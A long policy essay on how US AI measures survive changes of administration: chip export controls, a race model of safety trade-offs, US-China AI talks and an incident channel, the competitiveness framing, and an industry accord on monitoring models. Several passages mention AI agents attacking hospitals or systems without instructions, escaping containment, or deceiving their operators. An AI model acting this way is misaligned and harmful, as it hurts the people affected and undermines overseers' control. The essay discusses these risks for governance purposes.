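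Rivals also bargain with each other. In September 2025 the Trump administration issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own. It suspended the rule about six weeks later, as part of a truce in which China suspended its own limits on exports of rare earth minerals. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) points out that the rule remains in the regulations and the bureau can bring it back without further notice. The suspension was arguably a success, since China made a concession in return. But officials who value a control for what they can trade it for have a reason to give it up. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, complained in July 2026 that export controls had become a bargaining chip.

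### Investment, data and cars

Other China measures from the Biden years have been more stable. Congress wrote Biden's limits on outbound investment into the defense bill that Trump signed in December 2025. The law extends the limits to hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, and to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). The law authorizes $150 million a year for the program in fiscal years 2026 and 2027.

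The outbound investment regime is the clearest case of a China measure gaining strength after a change of party, though its final form is still open. Mondaq's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime* explains that the Treasury has 450 days from the law's enactment, until mid-March 2027, to write new rules that will settle exactly which technologies the limits cover. A lenient Treasury could define those technologies narrowly.

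The bulk data rules are still only regulations, but Trump's Justice Department put them into effect in April 2025 and added auditing and record-keeping requirements that October. The rule on connected vehicles, which have software that communicates with the outside world, has a longer bipartisan history. In 2019 Trump gave the Commerce Department power to block technology from foreign adversaries. Biden's officials used that power in January 2025 to ban certain Chinese and Russian software and hardware from cars, and Trump let the rule take effect in March. The software ban begins with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, so the president who takes office in January 2029 will oversee most of the compliance with the hardware ban.

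All of these measures have the same frame as the chip controls, and the data and vehicle rules rest on the same kind of executive action, so neither frame nor legal form explains why they have been more stable. A more likely reason is that the chip controls cost Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, billions of dollars, and its chief executive could take his complaint to the president. The vehicle rule helps protect American carmakers from Chinese competitors. Investors and data brokers lose some business under the other rules, but none of them had as much at stake in China as Nvidia.

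### Chip limits in the 2027 defense bill

Members of Congress from both parties have tried to make the chip controls harder to reverse by attaching three bills to the fiscal 2027 defense bill. Besides the AI OVERWATCH Act, these are the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported chips or monitor inventories, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the White House had commented on the measures and added language on overseas data centers but had not endorsed them.

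On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed. Eastland describes only small changes to the bills, mostly to the MATCH Act. American officials would have to negotiate with allies before imposing controls on those allies' companies, and equipment makers such as the Dutch firm ASML could still service restricted machines with permission. Neither chamber had yet passed the defense bill in its final form.

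Supporters of the GAIN AI Act used the same arguments about China in 2025 and failed. In January 2026 Mast's committee backed the AI OVERWATCH Act, and senators put it into their version of the defense bill that summer.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would change current policy less than its cross-party support might suggest. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips, which Trump already opposes selling, and leave H200s to case-by-case licensing. Congress would get 30 days to block a license by joint resolution, as Forkast explains. But the president can veto such a resolution, and Congress did not override Trump's vetoes of similar ones on arms sales.

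Accounts also differ on how long the Blackwell ban would last. The committee's January version set a minimum of two years, according to The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia's China win* (2026). Eastland gives at least 18 months for the December text, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent. If the bill became law in December 2026, a ban that began then and lasted only 18 months or two years would end before the next president took office.

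## What the China frame does to racing and to cooperation on shared risks

Chip controls aim to slow Chinese developers, but describing AI as a race with China may also make American developers and officials less willing to spend time on safety. This framing could also make it harder for the two governments to deal with dangers that threaten both, such as an AI agent that attacks hospitals without anyone's instructions. These would be drawbacks of the security frame even if it kept American measures in force.

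### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

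Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A's capability is 0.4 higher than team B's, and both know it. If A takes full precautions, B can win only by cutting its own safety to just below 0.6. B compares two expected values:

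B lets A win: 1 − e

B overtakes A: about 0.6

B holds back when enmity is 0.3, because it gets 0.7 by letting A win. If enmity rises to 0.5, letting A win gives B only 0.5, and B does better by cutting safety. B's choice changes at an enmity of 0.4, the size of A's lead. Above that level, A has to cut its own safety to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues show that A's safety then settles at its lead divided by enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, A's safety is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so A still wins, but with a 20 percent chance of disaster.

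The original model has no regulator. The last two columns of this table add one, keeping A's lead at 0.4.

| Enmity | A's safety with no rules | Chance of disaster with no rules | If only A must take full precautions | If both must keep safety at 0.7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% | 0% |

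A rule that binds only the leader can backfire. At an enmity of 0.5, B overtakes A with a safety level of about 0.6, and the chance of disaster doubles. At higher levels of enmity, the same rule makes disaster less likely, although A loses the race. A rule that binds both teams removes the danger at every level of enmity in the table, because B can no longer cut enough safety to catch up. Avoiding the danger therefore depends largely on whether Washington and Beijing could agree on a common minimum and verify each other's compliance.

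Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous, because a team that can see a close rival has more reason to take risks. For two teams with random capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and a 67 percent chance if each knows both.

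The model leaves out a great deal, since it assumes one race with one winner, equal enmity between all teams, and no learning from near misses. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that developers may need some safety for their systems to work at all, in which case precautions wouldn't always slow them down. The model also takes enmity as given, so it can't show that talk of beating China raises it. American companies would still race one another if no Chinese company were competing.

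### Deregulation in the name of security

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks talk of an AI race has already had an effect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the race. Each country that acts on this belief gives the others a reason to do the same, and all of them end up less safe.

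Much of his American evidence comes from what companies told the Trump administration in March 2025, when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could weaken national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, also partly for national security reasons. Anthropic asked the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers" to rapid deployment.

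These submissions show that companies use the rivalry to argue against regulation. They are weaker evidence that the rivalry caused the deregulation, since companies would probably have opposed costly rules anyway. In the same document, Anthropic asked for a stronger federal capacity to assess powerful AI systems, and OpenAI wanted the government to share classified threat intelligence. The China frame gave them an argument for some kinds of government involvement and against others.

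Abiri then tests three assumptions that the Regulation Sacrifice depends on: that a lead will last, that safety rules slow developers down substantially, and that getting ahead without such rules makes a country more secure on balance.

His best evidence is about how long leads last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the top American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. It shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted almost twelve times as much private investment in 2024. A user ranking is a weak measure of dangerous abilities, but the US testing center's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 also suggests a short lead. It put that Chinese model about level with an OpenAI model six months older.

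Abiri is less convincing on whether rules slow developers down. He cites a British program that lets financial companies try out new products under supervision, which cut the time to authorization by 40 percent. Companies that completed it also attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but investors may have preferred companies good enough to pass. Abiri also uses China's own rules to show that Chinese developers are not racing without restraint. The mandatory review delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. This rebuts the claim that China has no AI rules, but it also shows that a review can delay a developer by about as long as the American lead in 2026.

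China's rules don't amount to a common safety minimum, either. They require security assessments but also adherence to "core socialist values", and much of the review concerns what a chatbot says. Abiri notes that in 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, and he connects that decision to China's own wish to keep up.

### The replies to the race argument

The simplest reply is that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, long before American companies wrote their submissions. If an American president stopped talking about a race, Chinese laboratories would still try to catch up. Changing the language would help only if leaders on both sides fear losing the race more than their interests justify, and nobody has measured whether they do.

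Advocates of an American lead also argue that it could give the country time to be cautious. A country two years ahead could spend six months on safety work at a critical point and still finish first, while a country two months ahead could not. The race model supports this argument, because the leader's safety rises with its lead. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 80 percent with a lead of 0.1 and 20 percent with a lead of 0.4.

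But safety in the model depends on the lead divided by enmity, so a policy that increases both may not make the race any safer. If hostile measures raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader needs a lead of 0.64 to be as careful as it was with a lead of 0.4. The leader must also be willing to use the time it gains to be more careful. The United States began its atomic bomb program because it feared a German bomb, and continued it after Germany surrendered. A government that has told voters for years that every month counts may find it hard to announce that it now has time to wait.

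This argument is also weaker if the lead is only a few months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The model predicts the most risk in that situation.

### Threats to a nation and threats to humanity

Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, asked why powerful countries so often fail to act together against dangers that could destroy them all. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a security policy that would protect humanity from threats of its own making, including those that could end civilization. The usual national security policy protects one country, typically from another. Both policies can justify exceptional measures, but not the same ones. If the danger is China getting powerful AI first,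 the United States should move faster, but if the danger is the AI itself, each country has an interest in restraining everyone, including its own developers.

His dissertation compared three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. Its abstract is reproduced in a memorial on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Because no world government can act for humanity, Sears argued, the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. He thought three things decided which idea of security won:

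- how stable the balance of power was between states
- how much influence the domestic groups promoting each idea had, and what they stood to gain
- what political leaders believed about the threats

When these favored national security, fear of the rival outweighed fear of the common danger.

According to Haydn Belfield's *Nathan Sears* (2023), Sears counted nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter among the threats on which the great powers came to agree, and climate change and AI among those on which they did not. But countries can agree on a threat and sign a treaty without restraining themselves. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, doubts that the biological weapons treaty was much of a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons program in history.

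Sears's account also makes it hard to separate the effects of language from those of power. Leaders may speak of national survival because the balance of power is shifting, in which case the language results from the rivalry and changing it would achieve little. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, emphasize the system of sovereign states, in which policy makers tend to treat global dangers as permanent. The different meanings of "safety" that Guo and Zhang found are another obstacle to a general treaty on AI safety, but they matter much less for an agreement to report a cyberattack by a runaway agent, because both governments would recognize such an attack.

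Other scholars disagree about whether to use the language of security at all. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, criticizes Sears for his largely positive view of that language. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* recommends managing AI risks through ordinary politics, on the grounds that this would support cooperation for longer. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that protecting humanity will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. If that is right, advocates can keep the national frame, but they have to persuade officials that an accident in an American laboratory could hurt America as much as a Chinese attack could.

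### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office. That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no means of verification and required neither leader to give up anything he was known to want.

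Little more happened until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Rivals can easily discuss misuse by terrorists and criminals because neither has to admit fault. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, suggested keeping disputes over chips in separate meetings so that they wouldn't make the AI talks more tense.

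Officials discussed AI again in September during trade consultations, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. When Xi visited Washington days later, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Beijing said it respected Washington's wording for the dialogue's name but did not confirm Trump's claim that Xi liked the term "super intelligence".

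The White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

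Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident that an American developer hasn't disclosed. The FRONTIER Act would require such reports, but Congress had not passed it by early December. So the channel depends partly on a domestic safety law that American companies might resist by citing competition with China.

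In a November speech, Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. The report mentions no Chinese commitment on testing, so this is best read as an American statement of intent.

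Each of these steps came close to a hostile one.

| Cooperation | Rivalry at about the same time |
|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars on the same day |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | The Commerce Department tightened controls on chipmaking about two weeks later |
| Agreement to start a dialogue, May 2026 | The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" technology theft |
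| Incident channel, September 2026 | Trump opposed sharing the American lead in AI |
| Bessent's speech on testing, November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to chips in overseas data centers about a week later |

### What rivals could share

Cooperation on safety can help a rival in ways that neither side intends. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better commercial product and a more useful weapon. A detailed test for help with bioweapons has to contain information about making them. Sharing a new system's score on such a test also shows the other side how capable the system is. In the model of the race, that kind of information increased the danger.

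In their 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues asked whether work in each area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They concluded that research on verification and on shared protocols might be suitable for cooperation.

Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. For AI, this could involve confirming how a data center is using its chips without seeing the model it is training. Research on verification would be especially valuable because a common safety minimum does little if either side can secretly ignore it. But inspectors might learn something about the hardware, and a government that expects cheating may not trust a method its rival helped design.

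Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how to contain an agent that has escaped or whom to call about it. Governments can share a procedure without revealing which models they have. Bessent's exchange on testing could be limited to procedures, such as when to test and who should review the results, but exchanging the test questions would be riskier. Triolo told VOA that the incident channel would last only if the two sides found a way to protect sensitive information. A useful warning may have to describe the weakness an agent exploited, and the recipient could exploit it too.

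### Rivalry and arms control in the Cold War

The Cold War shows that leaders can cooperate with a country they publicly describe as a mortal threat. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, and in 1963 he agreed to a hotline with Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, and four years later he signed a treaty with it that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Belfield cites the 1972 limits on missile defenses as an excellent example of great-power cooperation.

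The closest precedent for the AI channel is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of accidents that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Each had an interest in preventing the other from mistaking an accident for an attack, so they did not have to trust each other's intentions or stop competing. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign hospital or power grid could cause the same mistake.

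Limits on the weapons themselves came later and did less to stop the competition. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, and their arsenals kept growing through much of the arms control era. Washington and Beijing cannot count each other's AI models by satellite, as the Americans and Soviets could count missile silos.

The record on AI looks similar so far. Rivalry language has coexisted with talks, a statement on nuclear weapons and an agreement to warn of accidents, but none of these requires either country to slow down, and there is still no binding limit on AI development. Abiri thinks the idea of a race makes such limits nearly impossible, and points out that at Bletchley in 2023 governments committed to little more than meeting again. He may be right, but mistrust and the difficulty of verification would be serious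 obstacles even if politicians stopped using the word "race".

The new arrangements are also easy to end. Biden's Geneva talks lapsed without anyone cancelling them, and the next president could let Trump's dialogue lapse the same way. The Moscow hotline has lasted since 1963 under presidents of both parties, with permanent equipment and staff who test it. Triolo expects the AI channel to need dedicated technical staff too, but neither government appears to have announced who they will be.

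## Competitiveness and innovation as the rival frame

Advocates who want AI measures to last could justify them as good for economic growth instead of national security. They would argue that testing, standards and measurement persuade people to trust AI, companies to buy it and other countries to import it from the United States. The Trump administration already talks this way, and both of its names for the testing center include the word "innovation".

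Growth and security can call for opposite policies, even when officials cite China as the reason for both. A security official may see a Chinese developer as a threat, while a trade official may see it as a competitor for customers. In February 2025 the Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, complained that members of Congress from both parties tended to put national security ahead of economic competition in AI.

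### How growth could keep a measure alive

The argument starts with customers' reluctance to adopt AI. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a set of recommendations to federal agencies. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a Washington think tank's annotated copy of the plan, includes a passage attributing the slow spread of AI in fields such as health care partly to distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. A hospital that can't judge a diagnostic system itself might buy one that has done well on a test designed by government scientists. The developer wants the government to keep testing because the test helped it make the sale.

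Companies would then defend the program in Washington. A NIST presentation quotes IBM advising the White House in 2025 to keep using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to bring allies' policies into line with American ones. Exporters have a particular interest in this, because they don't have to repeat tests in every country if foreign regulators accept their American results.

Economic departments would also have a reason to keep the program. They exist under every government, and their officials don't need a foreign threat to justify promoting an industry. The Commerce and State Departments and the White House science office run the American AI Exports Program, which promotes American chips, cloud services, models and security measures abroad, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty,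 and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes how the American delegation to a February 2026 summit in India offered other countries this technology while rejecting global governance of AI.

But the export argument has two weaknesses. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw a tension between calling for American "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. Foreign buyers may also trust a test less if the department that runs it is trying to sell them the product.

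### What happens when a test can block a sale

Industry support depends on what a measure costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a voluntary test brings a developer $20 million in extra profit from cautious buyers and costs $5 million in staff time. The developer gains $15 million and defends the program. Now suppose the tester can block a release, and the developer sees a 5 percent chance of losing a product worth $1 billion. That adds an expected loss of $50 million, which turns the $15 million gain into a net loss of $35 million. Buyers might trust a test more if a model could fail it, but the extra profit would have to rise from $20 million to $55 million for the developer to break even.

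The executive order of June 2026 fits this pattern because its review period shrank from 90 days to 30 after industry objected, according to PPC Land. OpenAI and Google welcomed the voluntary version, Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic called it an important step in "strengthening America's leadership in AI". Companies often praise a president's orders, so their statements are weaker evidence than the change in the draft.

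The bill to make the testing center permanent stays within the limits industry accepts. According to the House Science Committee, it would bar the center from making or enforcing rules. A later Congress that wanted mandatory testing would have to repeal that ban or use another agency.

Some business leaders support binding rules. Lau and colleagues describe a November 2026 proposal from the Leadership Now Project, a business group, for compulsory incident reports, liability rules and a government power to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. Companies that buy AI could benefit from rules whose costs fall mainly on developers. But developers have the most at stake in any particular rule, and probably lobby hardest.

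### Four measures with a record

| Measure | Legal form | Fate by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Statute, inside a defense law | In force after two changes of party |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 | Voluntary guidance that the Act required | Still in use, with a revision ordered in 2025 |
| National AI Research Resource pilot, 2024 | National Science Foundation program | Continued, with a bill to make it permanent |
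| CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | Statute | In force, but on terms that Trump has changed |

The National AI Initiative Act coordinates and funds federal work on AI. According to the U.S. Code chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, it established an office, a committee of agencies and an outside advisory committee. The House Science Committee led work on the bill, and Congress included it in the defense law for fiscal year 2021. Trump vetoed that law for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021.

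The Act combined an economic justification with the legal protection of a defense law, so the growth frame alone can't explain its survival. It also gave companies no duties that might have led them to seek its repeal. Legislators now build new measures on it. The U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the bill on the testing center, would amend the 2020 Act, and its stated purpose is continued American leadership in AI.

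NIST's framework helps organizations identify, measure and manage the risks of the AI they build or use. NIST describes it as voluntary and "rights-preserving". In the Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it. White House officials expected to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. In August 2026, thirteen months after the plan's release, NIST (2023) still described the revision on the original framework's web page as in progress.

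In April 2026, NIST proposed a version of the framework for operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*. But the instructions for revising the framework show that an economic justification, like a security one, can leave out work on equity.

Some of the disputed subjects have survived under other descriptions. In 2023 NIST formed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 organizations that helped it develop guidelines. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that NIST dropped "safety" from the group's name and added promoting American AI to its aims. One of the consortium's six new task groups still works with an intelligence research agency on bias and misinformation, so that analysts can use language models. NIST can apparently keep studying misinformation as a product defect while removing it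 from general guidance on risk.

The research computing pilot, which gives academics access to data and computing power, is the best evidence for the growth frame. The 2020 Act required a study of the idea, and Biden's Order 14110 directed the National Science Foundation to start a pilot, which it did in January 2024. Trump revoked the order a year later, but the pilot continued without a statute of its own. The Foundation then announced a center to operate the resource longer term. The House Science Committee also mentions a related project to build open AI models for science, with $75 million from the Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia.

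The order itself did not last, although it included measures to improve American innovation, competition and leadership, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Unlike the order, the pilot gave universities across the country something they wanted, asked technology companies only for voluntary contributions and had attracted support from both parties since 2020. Roll Call reported that Jay Obernolte argued for making the pilot permanent because advanced research might otherwise happen only behind closed doors at large companies.

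The CHIPS and Science Act set aside about $52 billion, mostly for chip factories and research. Supporters argued that it would create jobs and reduce dependence on Asian factories, so it had both an economic and a security justification. It passed the Senate 64 to 33 and the House 243 to 187, with a minority of Republicans in favor in each chamber. In March 2025 Trump asked Congress to get rid of it, but that July Congress raised its tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent.

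Trump still changed how the government spent the money. His administration converted unpaid grants to Intel into a stake in the company. The Commerce Department also ended its contract with the nonprofit that ran a national chip research center, and NIST took control of $7.4 billion in research funds, according to the House Science Committee. The law still serves its main function of paying companies to make chips in the United States, but recipients could not count on the original terms.

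All four measures offer money, equipment or advice. Their record is encouraging for advocates who want a budget for testing, but it does not show whether a growth frame could protect a rule that restricts developers.

### The same argument for removing rules

The Action Plan's first recommendations were about removing regulation. The White House wrote that American companies "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" and told agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hindered AI. It also wanted them to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding where to spend federal AI money.

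State laws had already become the main target. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a large budget bill to bar states for ten years from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Chilukuri thought the Action Plan's funding policy, published three weeks later, was meant to have a similar effect.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast reports that it directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan combined federal rules with a three-year block on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers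 from 42 states signed a letter opposing the block.

The administration applied this argument even to a Republican bill in Utah. Representative Doug Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have exposed them to lawsuits if they punished whistleblowers. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia later defeated a sitting Republican senator in a primary by more than two to one. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to reintroduce the bill.

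People who favor growth disagree about whether safety rules speed up or slow down AI adoption. The trade group CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion from taxes on the growth it expects from faster adoption. CCIA's economist assumed the size of that speedup, so the estimate can't settle the question. If distrust is holding buyers back, as the White House suggested in the Action Plan, some rules could increase adoption.

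The European Union also delayed parts of its AI Act in the name of competitiveness. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* dates the change to July 2026. The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so lawmakers could still agree on new prohibitions while delaying broader duties. The delay shows that a statute can stay in force while its main obligations are postponed by more than a year.

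American efforts to remove rules may also be hard to make durable. The next president can revoke Order 14365, and the Senate's vote on the moratorium suggests that a broad ban on state laws would be hard to enact.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

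Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to keep the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an outside auditor or evaluator would check it again. Both would report to an independent committee of the company's board, which would make sure the company fixed any problems.

The signers presented these controls as a way to earn trust and stay ahead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the accord as a way "to win safely" (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). At the same event, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

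The accord sets no penalty for breaking a promise. It also has no government-appointed auditor or common test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company's audit could be much easier to pass than another's. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". The signers did commit to the controls whether or not they become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

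On December 3, the companies agreed with Trump's officials to form internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, CNA reported. They also aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January. In early December, it was too soon to judge whether the companies would comply.

Under the accord, the companies promised to meet regularly to set standards, but competitors who agree on how to behave can violate antitrust law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs had already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A company that fears such a suit may avoid discussing a joint slowdown, even though that measure would matter most in an emergency.

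Biden had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, in July and September 2023. Such agreements evidently appeal to presidents of both parties, but a new president can let an earlier one lapse by not following up on it. Outside audits may last longer where states require or support them. Crowell & Moring mention an Illinois law that requires safety audits and a new California process for validating auditors. If the audits outlast Trump's presidency, state laws may be part of the reason, though his administration has tried to stop laws of this kind.

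### What each frame can justify

| Measure | National security | Competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary model testing | Finds abilities that attackers could use | Gives buyers a reason to trust a product |
| Technical standards | Protect government and infrastructure | Help companies sell in several countries |
| Published test results | Weak case, since they may help attackers | Strong case, since buyers need them |
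| Computing for researchers | Weak case outside defense work | Strong case |
| Chip export controls | Strong case | Divided, since they protect a lead but cost sales |
| Compulsory incident reports | Strong case for break-ins and attacks | Weak case, unless they replace differing state rules |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | Possible in an emergency | Weak case |
| Limits on building more capable models | Difficult while rivals continue | Weakest case |

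Evaluation and standards fit both the competitiveness and national security frames, and officials often use the two together. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed general research on measuring AI, national security tests, and standards for high-security data centers as work under the Action Plan. An advocate who wants more money for evaluation can therefore make the competitiveness argument to the Commerce Department and the national security argument to the armed services committees.

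Growth also gives a reason to work on misalignment, because an AI system that ignores its owner's instructions is a defective product even if it attacks no one. The White House recommended research in the Action Plan on how AI systems work internally and how to keep them under human control. October's voluntary practices on AI agents define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas a system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Executive Gov reported that NIST presented the practices as progress on the Action Plan and a way to strengthen public confidence.

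Customers can reward safety only when they can see it. They cannot judge how a company uses an unreleased model internally, and a model that behaves well in a demonstration may sell even if it later deceives its operators. A growth frame works best for faults that would cost a company sales, which excludes some of the most serious forms of misalignment.

Limits on development are the hardest measure to defend as good for growth, because they hold back the industry that officials have promised to promote. Supporters can reply that a disaster would destroy public trust and the market with it. But a company that holds back is at a disadvantage immediately, while its competitors share the benefit of avoiding a disaster. A rule that bound every American developer would remove that disadvantage among them, though they could still complain about competitors in China.

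Companies may accept some federal duties in exchange for relief from state laws. Matt Schruers, the president of CCIA, said at a panel on December 1 that the real question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach". The original FRONTIER Act offered companies part of that bargain, but Trahan's rewrite would keep the federal duties and remove most of the relief.
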